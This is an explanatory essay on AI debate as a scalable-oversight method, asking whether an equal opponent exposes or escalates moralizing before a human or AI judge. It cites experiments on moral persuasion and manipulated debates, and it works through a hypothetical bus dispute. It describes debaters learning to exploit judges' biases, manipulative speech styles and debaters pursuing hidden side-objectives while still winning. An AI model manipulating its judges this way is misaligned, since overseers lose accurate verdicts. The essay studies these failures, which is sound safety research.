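# Does Symmetric AI Debate Neutralize or Escalate Moralizing?

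## What is AI debate, and what does it mean to moralize a dispute?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and the verdict determines the debaters' reward. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep feedback reliable when a task is too hard for the supervisor to grade directly. A judge who cannot check an answer alone may still be able to tell which of two rival experts has the better case, as juries try to do.

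A speaker moralizes a dispute about means, costs or facts by presenting it as one of right against wrong, so that disagreement or compromise looks immoral. People were doing this in politics and at home long before AI debate existed, and an AI system rewarded for persuading a judge could learn to do it too. Whether an equally able opponent would stop the moralizing or copy it depends first on how the debate game works.

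### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries only to maximize its own chance of winning. The judge follows a simple instruction, for instance that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing".

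"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer thinks another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge follows one line of objection and reply instead of hearing every point for and against each place, so she relies on the debaters to have picked the line that matters.

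In a mathematical version of debate, the judge is an algorithm H that can check a statement in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. On its own, H answers only the questions it can compute directly. With one adviser, it can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true", because the adviser finds the proof x and H checks it. With an opponent as well, it can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is true", so Alice wins only if her statement survives every reply Bob could make. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. They acknowledge at the end of *AI safety via debate* that it assumes a judge who is limited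 but makes no errors, whereas moralizing is a way to influence a judge who does make errors.

The debaters learn through self-play, in which copies of one model compete and the model learns from who wins, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can simply state its answer without a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is a recent attempt to apply debate training to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a strong model learning from the verdicts of a weaker, fixed judge. Many other experiments only prompt ready-made models to debate and then look at the verdicts. This difference matters a lot for moralizing, because a prompted model argues however its earlier training inclined it to, while a model in self-play learns to argue in whatever way wins.

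### The central hope

The case for AI debate rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as a hypothesis, and their first test of it was modest. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, accuracy rose to 88.9%. But the debaters could not fake pixels, and identifying a digit is not a moral question.

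The best recent evidence with human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one answer without an opponent, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which partly explains the low starting accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also warn of judge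 hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

These were disputes of fact, and a debater can answer a false statement by showing that it is false. Under the original proposal, judges would automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, a perfect debater would never lie under this rule. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the rule in its experiments. The rule would do little against moralizing anyway, because a moralizing speech can contain no false statements, and the opponent then has to show that it is irrelevant.

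*AI safety via debate*, which introduced the game, anticipated some of this. It recommends telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side has revealed it. It also describes a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge may still be tempted to believe the emotional one. OpenAI's companion announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), asked for tests on value-laden questions with biased human judges.

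### What "symmetric" equalizes

A symmetric debate gives both sides equal ability, turns, permitted moves and rewards. Equal ability is easy to arrange, since the same model can play both sides. It is also essential, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one could not refute. Equal turns are harder to arrange. If the debaters alternate, whoever speaks second in a round has already read the opponent's latest argument, and in the final round the opponent cannot reply. In simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds, so neither has these advantages.

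One answer must have better evidence than the other, or the judge would have nothing to find out. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but experimenters usually assign one side the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The honest debater is then the one who is assigned the answer the evidence favours and argues for it without deception.

That definition leaves out the debater's beliefs, which affect how persuasive it is. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the stances of four models on moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, then had them debate 145 of these. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. Two copies of one model on opposite sides can therefore be equal in ability but not in persuasiveness. The researchers also made the models argue both positions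 in the simultaneous debates, reasoning that some positions are easier to defend, above all in clear-cut moral cases. Presumably some positions also offer more material for moralizing, so both sides may be allowed to moralize while only one has many victims and villains to point to.

### Moral argument and moralizing

Linguists have tried to define moralizing. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,503 German passages from parliamentary debates, letters to the editor, court reports and four other genres, and marked about a fifth of them as moralizations. They looked for one or more moral values, such as fairness or care; a stated or implied demand; and the participants who make the demand, should meet it, or stand to gain or lose from it. The value must also serve as an argument for the demand, so moral vocabulary alone is not enough. For example,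 a report that researchers gathered data on child poverty does not count. A passage does count if it complains that the mayor ignores child poverty while championing prestige projects, then calls for politicians to be held to account.

Becker and colleagues use the term neutrally and broadly. One of their examples is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." That usage is too broad for studying AI debate, because a debater who could not mention suffering would have little to contribute on most public questions. The sentence is better described as a moral argument. A moral argument gives reasons why a value bears on the decision, and others can dispute it or weigh that value against others. A listener can ask how much suffering there is, or weigh it against farmers' livelihoods. The speaker would be moralizing in the narrower sense if they added that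 only a brute would ask such a question. This narrower kind of moralizing is not typical of the corpus, where speakers tend to stress who would benefit rather than who deserves blame.

A hypothetical local dispute can illustrate the difference between ordinary disagreement and moralizing. A town pays for an evening bus that few people use, and the council is considering replacing it with on-demand vans that passengers book by phone. The ridership records and the operators' quotes favour the vans, though not overwhelmingly, and nobody is sure how long people would wait on a wet Friday night. The council could also try the vans for six months before deciding.

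Suppose a councillor argues that replacing the bus would be unjust if the vans cannot carry wheelchairs. This claim is perhaps strong enough to settle the matter, but it is still a moral argument because it depends on a fact about the vans that anyone can check. Strength of feeling is also a poor guide to whether someone is moralizing. "It is a disgrace to drive four people round the ring road in a fifty-seat bus, so let us try the vans until spring" is bad-tempered, but it leaves the other side free to answer and proposes the trial itself. A harder case is the bare statement that the council has a duty to its most vulnerable residents, which everyone in the room accepts. A speaker who goes on to explain what the duty requires of the timetable is making a moral argument, while one who uses the statement to suggest that the other side would shirk the duty is moralizing. A rough test is whether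 someone who accepts the value could still vote the other way without looking wicked, though annotators will not always agree on the result.

A debater arguing to keep the bus would fail that test by saying, "A council that takes away the last bus is telling its cleaners, its nurses and its old people that they no longer count. Decent people do not haggle over whether to leave their neighbours stranded in the dark." The second sentence rules out the six-month trial without mentioning it.

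The debater for the vans could respond with exposure, which means showing the judge that the opponent is moralizing and what factual or practical question the moralizing hides: "My opponent calls the change indecent but never asks whether the vans would get those same cleaners and nurses home, and that is what the council needs to know. The operators promise a wait of about fifteen minutes at two thirds of the cost, and a six-month trial would show whether they can keep that promise."

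Or it could escalate by answering with stronger moralizing: "The real cruelty is to send an empty bus past the homes of disabled residents who cannot reach the stop, so that councillors can feel kind. Anyone who defends that has already abandoned these people, and nobody runs a trial to find out whether abandonment is wrong."

The escalating reply keeps the opponent's theme of abandonment but directs it at someone else. A similar move appears in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026), a study of AI agents in economic games such as bargaining. A language model in the study was told to use whichever moral frame (fairness, care, loyalty, authority or purity) was most persuasive to the opponent. Some of its messages kept the opponent's concepts but changed the target, which the study calls "rhetorical counter-framing". The agents were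 addressing each other and had no judge to persuade, so the examples show that a model can produce the move, but not whether it would help a debater win in AI debate.

No published experiment appears to have trained AI debaters and then measured how much they moralize. In the closest study, *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human debates on 60 topics from Chinese competitions with debates that five AI systems generated on the same topics. They scored each text for appeals to ten broad values, including security, tradition and benevolence. On average, the human debates appealed to 4.9 of the ten values and the AI debates to 5.4 to 5.6. The AI systems also spread their appeals more evenly across values within a single speech, and judges from university debating teams usually found the human debates more focused. These results suggest that prompted models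 readily appeal to values. But appealing to safety, fairness and comfort together is rather different from resting a whole case on decency, and Li and colleagues did not measure moralizing or who would win.

### Who wins, who is right, and what remains possible

If the judge decides in favor of the vans, one thing to record is which side won and what kind of speech it used. The overall win rate is uninformative in self-play, because a model playing against itself wins half its games whatever it does. It is more useful to measure how often a moralizing speech beats a plain one, or how often a reply that exposes moralizing beats one that escalates it.

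How often the judge is right is a separate question from how often moralizing wins, because the moralizer may hold the better answer. Measuring accuracy also requires a standard for which answer is correct. The bus dispute has one only because the example stipulates that the evidence favours the vans. Carro and colleagues had no such standard for their moral dilemmas, so they could report who persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was correct.

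A debate's verdict does not show whether compromise is still acceptable afterwards. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, explain why in general terms. They give a debater the combined objective U = Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success at the official task (winning), Ψ is any other effect of the exchange, and λ is the weight the debater gives that effect. Many different speeches may win often enough, and the debater is free to pick whichever of them does most for Ψ. In their worked case, Ψ is the amount of information that the transcript leaks about a hidden hypothesis. Small distortions left the outcome of the debate unchanged, while the leak could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a theoretical model, and leaking information is not moralizing, but a debater in the bus debate has the same freedom. Both the exposing reply and the escalating reply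 can win a correct verdict for the vans. The council can easily keep the bus in reserve and review the figures in six months after the exposing reply, but after the escalating one that arrangement may look like six more months of cruelty.

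## What does moralizing do to the person who must decide?

Moralizing goes unanswered in consultancy, where a single speaker addresses the judge and can call the other option indecent. The speech may move the judge towards the speaker's answer. It may also change how she holds that answer, so that she comes to see the evening bus as the only service a decent person could choose, rather than the better of the two. Psychologists and political scientists have measured both effects, mostly by giving people short political messages or asking about their existing views. Compared with a good practical argument, a moral appeal seems to affect how people hold a view more than which view they hold.

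### Moral conviction

Moral conviction is a person's sense that their position on an issue rests on their beliefs about right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure it by asking people how far a position reflects their "core moral beliefs and convictions" and connects to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. They don't ask for reasons, because people often struggle to explain why something strikes them as wrong and readily invent an explanation afterwards.

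A strong attitude need not be a moral one. A nurse who takes the evening bus home may badly want to keep it, yet think that councillors who prefer the vans have just miscalculated. Another resident, who never takes the bus, may think that scrapping it would be wrong in the way that stealing is wrong. Only the second resident has a moral conviction. People tend to treat such convictions as facts that hold for everyone, which makes compromise look senseless. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, compare it to compromising on the answer to 2 + 2.

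Some people hold moral convictions even about dull practical issues. In 2012 the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey project, asked 1,314 people about a selection from ten political issues. The budget deficit attracted the least moral conviction and education the most, ahead of abortion. But the averages for the deficit and education were only 0.17 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and people's moral conviction about any single issue varied far more than that. A debater who moralizes a bus timetable will therefore probably find some judges who already see it as a moral issue.

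### What a moral appeal adds to a practical one

Kodapanakkal and colleagues compared moral and practical appeals. In three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, they tried to turn people against a new technology, which was crime surveillance in the first experiment and hiring algorithms in the other two. Some participants read a moral message, with words such as "harmful" and "immoral". Others read a practical one about cost and inefficiency, a control group read only a neutral description, and no one read an argument in favor of the technology.

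The two kinds of message were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, a message about harm lowered support for surveillance by 0.44 standard deviations relative to the control group, and the practical message lowered it by 0.43. In the third, the figures were 0.78 and 0.67. But the messages differed in their effect on moral conviction. The moral messages raised it in every experiment, by between 0.16 and 0.55 standard deviations, while the practical message lowered it by 0.15 and 0.20 in the two experiments on hiring. In the surveillance experiment, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. In the third experiment, the practical message made people more certain and more extreme in their opposition while lowering their moral conviction, which is good evidence that moral conviction is more than strength of feeling.

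A debater with a sound practical case therefore gains little persuasive power by switching to a moral one. A debater with a weak practical case might gain more, but the experiments don't settle that, because both the moral and the practical messages came with a factual example of the technology's disadvantages. The moral messages were also closer to moral argument than to moralizing. They called the technology harmful or unfair but did not suggest that only a bad person would support it. A speech that did suggest this might raise moral conviction further, or it might annoy people.

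Researchers disagree about how a message turns an opinion into a moral conviction. *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* (Clifford, 2019) reports three experiments on food politics, where public opinion was still forming. Persuasive messages, particularly those that provoked anger and disgust, made people see the issues in more moral terms and polarized their opinions. The effect of reading one message lasted at least two weeks. Clifford's analysis suggested that both emotions helped moralize attitudes, but only anger explained the polarization.

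Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan (2020), in *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization*, tried to induce these emotions directly in a large experiment with a preregistered analysis. The experiment made people angry but not disgusted, and their moral conviction did not change. In an exploratory analysis, Wisneski and colleagues found that people who saw more harm in an issue later moralized it more, whereas disgust, anger and sadness made no difference. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found more anger and disgust among readers of their moral messages, but only disgust was associated with moral conviction in both of the experiments that measured it. Clifford's account could still be right about disgust, since Wisneski and colleagues did not manage to induce it, but anger on its own now looks like a doubtful cause.

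The disagreement matters for AI debate because an opponent can dispute a claim of harm. If judges moralize the bus because they believe nurses will be stranded, evidence that the vans will pick the nurses up should weaken their conviction as well as the argument, but it may have less effect if they moralize the bus because they are angry. The length of the messages may matter too. Kodapanakkal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which moral and pragmatic messages did not differ in their effect on moral conviction, and suspect the messages were too brief. Debaters limited to 100 words a turn, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, may have little room to create a new conviction, though they could still appeal to one the judge already has.

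### The cost to compromise

Moral conviction matters most when the sensible outcome is a compromise. Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, tested this in three studies. In the first, 1,610 people gave their views on five political issues, such as whether to rescue Social Security, the American pension system, by raising taxes or cutting benefits. The main result, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, was that people who saw an issue in moral terms were much less willing to accept a compromise on it, whether or not their views were extreme. Seeing an issue in moral terms predicted this unwillingness better than how important people found the issue or how much it affected them.

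The second study asked 1,345 people about Social Security alone and then described two candidates for Congress. Both candidates shared the participant's view, but one was willing to negotiate on part of it. People with stronger moral convictions were less inclined to support the negotiator.

Ryan then offered participants money. Those who opposed cuts to Social Security could take up to $4, but taking any of it also sent money to the Tea Party Patriots, a group that wanted cuts. If a participant took the full $4, the group received $5. People who favoured cuts got the same offer, except that taking the money funded a progressive organization. About 65% of those who opposed cuts took nothing, as did 44% of those who favoured them. People with stronger moral convictions were more likely to refuse the money, although the link weakened once Ryan controlled for other features of their attitudes,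 including extremity.

*Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2020) used bargaining experiments with money at stake rather than surveys. Participants with stronger moral convictions bargained more aggressively, which may be one reason deals are harder to reach on some political issues than on others. Liberals and conservatives also differed considerably in which issues they held their strongest moral convictions about. But both this work and Ryan's measured convictions that people already had. People who dislike compromise may also be quicker to call an issue moral, so neither can show what a moralizing speech would do.

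Kodapanakkal and colleagues closed part of that gap in their third experiment by adapting the bargaining game. After reading a message about hiring algorithms, participants learned that they would play against someone with the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and the two reached a deal only if they chose the same policy. The researchers measured compromise as the share of the payoff that a participant's choice would give the opponent. Readers of the moral message conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group, while readers of the practical message conceded about as much.

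The effect is small, and results on some related measures were mixed. The moral message increased support for an uncompromising candidate but did not reliably reduce support for one willing to negotiate. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than the surveys for the claim that a one-sided moral appeal can itself make people less flexible, because participants were randomly assigned.

### Taboo trade-offs

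The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs helps explain the inflexibility. People treat some values as protected and refuse to exchange them for money or convenience. Most parents, for example, would be offended by the very question of how much money they would accept to harm their child. A taboo trade-off sets a protected value against an ordinary one such as money, and others think less of a person for even doing the calculation. A choice between two protected values, such as one patient's life and another's, is painful but does not carry the same stigma.

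Offering people more in exchange for a concession can therefore make them more opposed to it. Atran, Ginges and their colleagues studied Israelis and Palestinians who regarded disputed land as sacred. Adding material incentives to a proposed concession increased their support for violent opposition.

The line in the bus dispute about decent people not haggling over their neighbours works the same way, by presenting any comparison of costs as an offence against those neighbours. A debater who replies that the vans cost a third less has given the relevant figure, but a judge who has accepted the moralizing may take it as proof that the debater puts a price on nurses. The judge might react differently if the debater described the saving as a second van for disabled residents, because the choice would then be between two groups of vulnerable people.

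An argument about cost can still persuade, even though some trade-offs are taboo. The practical message in Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments was largely about money, and it persuaded people while lowering their moral conviction. Probably few participants had a protected value at stake in the purchase of hiring software. Talk of cost seems to calm a dispute when the judge does not yet regard the issue as sacred, and to offend her when she does. A moralizer therefore has reason to speak before the judge starts to think of the issue as a matter of cost. Speaking order and judges who arrive with a protected value need separate treatment.

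### From an attitude to a verdict

Most of these experiments measured attitudes on a scale, but a judge in AI debate picks one of two answers. The same shift in attitude can change many verdicts or very few. Suppose judges' views of the vans form a bell curve, each judge votes for the side she leans towards, and a speech for the bus moves everyone 0.44 standard deviations towards the bus, the same size of shift as the message about harm produced in the surveillance experiment. If the judges were evenly divided beforehand, support for the vans would fall from 50% to 33%. If 93% had favoured the vans, support would fall only to about 85%. An equally persuasive practical speech would change just as many votes.

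This calculation leaves out moral conviction, because the verdict records which answer a judge chose, not whether she thinks the other one is wicked. Moral conviction can still affect the verdict by making a judge unwilling to compromise. If the question is whether to run a six-month trial of the vans, the trial is itself a compromise, and such a judge will vote against it. Ryan's study of the two candidates is close to this case, although participants rated each candidate separately and did not have to choose between them.

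People with moralized attitudes are generally harder to persuade, so a judge who has come to see the bus as a test of decency may give less weight to the ridership figures in the next round. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018), a research review, argues that moral convictions bias people's thinking and contribute to the rejection of science and technology. Such bias would be a serious problem in debates about facts, where the judge must follow the evidence.

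Moralizing may also affect whether the people who have to live with a decision accept it. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to legalize physician-assisted suicide. Skitka and two colleagues found that people's moral convictions about the practice were a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinions of the Court's legitimacy. An overseer who wants the public to trust verdicts from AI debate should perhaps worry about moralizing even if it never changes who wins.

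### When moralizing backfires

Claiming the moral high ground can also backfire. In one form of this, which psychologists call do-gooder derogation, people think less of someone for acting on moral grounds. Minson and Monin, who named the effect in 2012, found that meat eaters were more hostile to vegetarians when they imagined vegetarians judging them.

An earlier experiment by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez suggests that people feel this resentment mainly when moral criticism reflects on them. Participants had to pick a suspect from a line-up in which the obvious choice was the only African American. One person refused, calling the task offensive. Participants who had already completed the task found this person more hostile and self-righteous than did onlookers who had not faced the choice. The onlookers tended to think well of the refuser, and participants who received reassurance about their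 own morals were less harsh.

Moralizers also risk looking hypocritical. Sparkman and Attari write that climate campaigners with large carbon footprints lose credibility, while those who live impeccably may make their listeners feel judged. An AI debater has no private life, so an opponent can only accuse it of hypocrisy within the debate, for example for claiming to speak for the vulnerable while ignoring disabled residents who cannot reach the bus stop. Judges may also discount its indignation if they know that an experimenter assigned its position and that a copy of the same model is arguing the opposite.

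Judges in AI debate are usually onlookers. If a debater accuses the council of cruelty, a judge with no connection to the council has no reason to feel insulted, so the appeal may help the debater with little risk of losing goodwill. The judge may feel accused, however, if they are a councillor who voted to cut the bus last year, or if the speech implies that anyone who hesitates is heartless, since the judge may well be hesitating. Moralizing is most likely to do the debater more harm than good when the judge feels accused and a good practical argument was available. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found moral and practical messages roughly equally persuasive, so even a modest loss of goodwill could make the practical one the better choice. A debater with a poor practical case and an uninvolved judge has an incentive to moralize. This is an inference from separate studies, however, and the work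 on derogation mostly measured how much people liked the speaker, not whether they voted for the speaker's answer.

### AI judges

An AI judge might react differently, and it is unclear whether it would show anything like resentment. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested one relevant bias, the virtuous victim effect, which is the tendency to regard people as more moral because someone has wronged them, even though being wronged reveals nothing about their character. A debater can moralize by filling a speech with victims in the hope that their apparent virtue will make its answer more appealing.

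Liu gave five models from 2025 two versions of a short story in which a student, Lucia, lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, and Liu averaged ten valid answers for each version. All five rated Lucia higher when she was the victim. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 0.5 for people in an earlier experiment.

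A second story, about sexual assault, was less informative. Some models refused to answer, and two had already given the woman the maximum score of 9 in the version where nothing happened to her, so their ratings of her could not rise. The study had ten answers per version and only one usable story, so it is only a first indication that AI judges may be at least as sympathetic to victims as people are. The models' age matters little, because the judge in AI debate is supposed to be weaker than the debaters.

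The larger limitation is that Liu didn't ask the models to decide anything about Lucia. A judge could think more highly of her and still correctly rule that she had agreed to lend the iPad at her own risk. Liu did ask for rulings in some other tests, including an employment discrimination case in which only the employer's prestige changed. The models awarded about 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation against the prestigious company. This shows that a detail unrelated to the alleged wrong can change what an AI judge awards, but the test involved neither a moral appeal nor a choice between two answers. Liu also cites earlier research that found sentiment bias, among other biases, in language models acting as judges. To learn whether moralizing wins debates before an AI judge, researchers would need to hold the evidence about the vans fixed, add the line about decent people to one side's speech,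 and count how many verdicts change.

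## Can an honest debater defeat moralizing by pointing it out?

Nobody contradicts a moralizing AI in consultancy, but in debate it faces an opponent that is trying to win and can tell the judge that it is moralizing. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists "pointing out biases which might mislead the judge" among a debater's possible moves. It suggests that a biased judge could still produce unbiased debates if she is willing to adjust once a debater reveals the bias. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues give the opponent the similar job of pointing out flaws that people could not easily find themselves. Their argument also requires that a system that does well at debate be mostly honest, but an honest system could still moralize.

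The hope that exposure defeats moralizing depends on four premises:

1. The opponent can identify the moralizing.
2. The judge can check the accusation.
3. A judge who sees that a speech is moralizing gives it less weight.
4. Having discounted the speech, she goes back to the evidence.

In the bus dispute, the debater for the vans must notice and point out that the line about decent people not haggling rules out a six-month trial. The judge must be able to confirm this, give the line less weight and return to the ridership records. If she fails at any of these steps, pointing out the moralizing does little to help the honest debater.

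Irving and Askell also describe how debate could make matters worse. A judge with an ethical bias may readily accept statements that reinforce it, and debaters would then learn to supply them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate corrects the biases of judges above some threshold of quality and amplifies the biases of those below it, though they call this only an intuition.

### Spotting the move

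An equal opponent might not reliably spot moralizing, even though a model that can write a moralizing speech presumably has some grasp of what makes it moralizing. Language models were only moderately good at the task when Becker and colleagues tested them on the Moralization Corpus, and people did not fully agree with one another either.

Two annotators with a background in linguistics labelled each passage independently, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The differences were larger when Becker and colleagues gave 150 passages to people with varying experience of the project. Two student assistants labelled 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizations, three experts 38% on average, and five language models 59%, although all had the same detailed instructions.

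The best combination of model and instructions reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the full test set. An F1 score falls when a model flags the wrong passages or misses the right ones. Macro-F1 averages the scores for moralizing and non-moralizing passages, so a model cannot do well by calling everything moralizing. The same model scored only 0.55 with minimal instructions, so a debater would probably need a clear definition of moralizing. Becker and colleagues used fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and today's strongest models may well do better.

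The models often flagged passages that merely contained words such as "duty" or "responsibility", for instance in a description of historical events. A debater that mentions the council's duty in passing might therefore be wrongly accused of moralizing. The models also tended to miss implicit demands, which accounted for 43 of the 51 cases in which they overlooked a demand. A skilled moralizer could exploit this by saying "Decent people do not haggle" without explicitly asking for a vote.

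These results come from German texts and depend on the corpus's broad definition of moralizing. No published test appears to measure how well models detect moralizing in the narrower sense.

Even an accurate opponent may not help a judge much if she could have spotted the problem herself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found this pattern with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no reliable difference in the other two.

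The critic helped where it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to make it helpful. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

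If the rule carries over to moralizing, the opponent must recognize moralizing better than the judge does, but it is far from certain that debaters do. A debater may know much more than the judge about bus operations, but nobody needs expertise to notice that a speaker is calling them heartless. The debater's advantage may instead be knowing which fact the moralizing hides, such as the waiting time the operators have promised.

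Models and people may also disagree about what counts as moralizing. If an opponent flags moralizing as freely as the models did, and the judge sees as little of it as the students did, she will find many of the accusations unconvincing.

### Checking the accusation

The successful critics gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges did the checking themselves. In the three successful pairings, they did so in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed from full debates. In the other two pairings, judges checked less when a critic was present. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. Elasky and colleagues write that these judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize instead of a claim to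 verify. A critic can therefore make a weak AI judge less careful, and a debater who accuses an opponent of moralizing could have the same effect.

Some parts of an accusation of moralizing are easy to check. The judge can confirm from the transcript that the debater for the bus said "Decent people do not haggle" and never mentioned how long passengers would wait for a van. She will find it harder to establish that the line was unfair, because that depends on whether decency settles the question, which the two sides dispute.

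This raises a more basic doubt about whether people know the rules of good moral argument. *AI safety via debate* compares debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good, but she can watch two experts continue the game from there and count the score at the end. This works because everyone agrees on the rules and no move can change them.

People don't agree on how to judge moral arguments. They disagree about whether a description of a nurse waiting in the dark is a relevant consideration or a trick, and the same person may answer differently when she is angry. A speech can also change the standards a judge applies to the next one. Once she accepts that decent people don't weigh trade-offs, she may see a comparison of them as unfair. If some arguments persuade people who would reject them on reflection, debaters trained to win will tend to find those arguments.

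An overseer could give the judge explicit rules about which moral appeals to ignore. But whoever writes the rules must already know which appeals are legitimate, and debate was supposed to help people answer such difficult questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledge in *AI safety via debate* that someone could easily trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether the bias changes when a debate has two or three steps instead of one.

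The doubt is most serious when the debaters disagree about the values themselves. In the bus dispute, both sides want the nurses to get home, so the judge only needs to require that a debater who warns that people will be stranded give a reason to think so. People with very different moral views could accept that modest rule. Pointing out moralizing therefore looks more promising in a practical dispute that a debater has moralized than in a dispute that was moral from the start.

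### The detective-story experiment

The best evidence on whether judges discount a manipulative style comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The study used four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had thought guilty. Each debater made three speeches, first presenting facts, then arguing its case, then rebutting the other side. Debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones. The judges read the debate but not the story.

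Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four manipulative styles:

- Anchoring: the debater kept returning to the facts from the opening as the frame for its later arguments.
- Verbosity: the debater used more words and an extra supporting reason.
- Jargon: the debater used legal or forensic language that added no substance.
- Fallacies: the debater relied on one of seven fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's argument.

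Moralizing was not one of the four styles. The closest thing to it was the fallacy of moral equivalence, which treats a minor wrong as though it were as bad as a serious one. Liu and colleagues report it together with the six other fallacies, so their results do not show its separate effect.

Each story had one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, because the researchers wrote two versions of each of the four styles for each side. That made 68 debates. The manipulative side was right as often as it was wrong, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and moved none away. The experiment therefore tested manipulation that already worked on some models, and typical examples might have weaker effects.

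The analysis included 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for identifying the culprit. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a manipulative style and 49.7% when its opponent did. The average shift towards the manipulative side was half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant.

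The side that spoke first won 70.8% of the plain debates, slightly more than when it used a manipulative style. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the experiment gives better evidence that it matters which side is manipulative than that either side can gain by abandoning plain speech.

After giving a verdict, judges said whether they had noticed any bias in the debate and which side had shown more of it. Of the 297 who had judged manipulated debates, 88 (30%) correctly named the manipulative side. These judges had ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 33 judges also identified the style correctly.

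This correlation is consistent with people discounting manipulation once they see it, but there are other possible explanations. Judges answered the questions after giving their verdicts, and may have been more willing to call a side biased because they had just voted against it. Careful readers may also be better at both noticing manipulation and resisting it. To find out whether recognizing manipulation changes verdicts, researchers would have to alert some randomly chosen judges to it.

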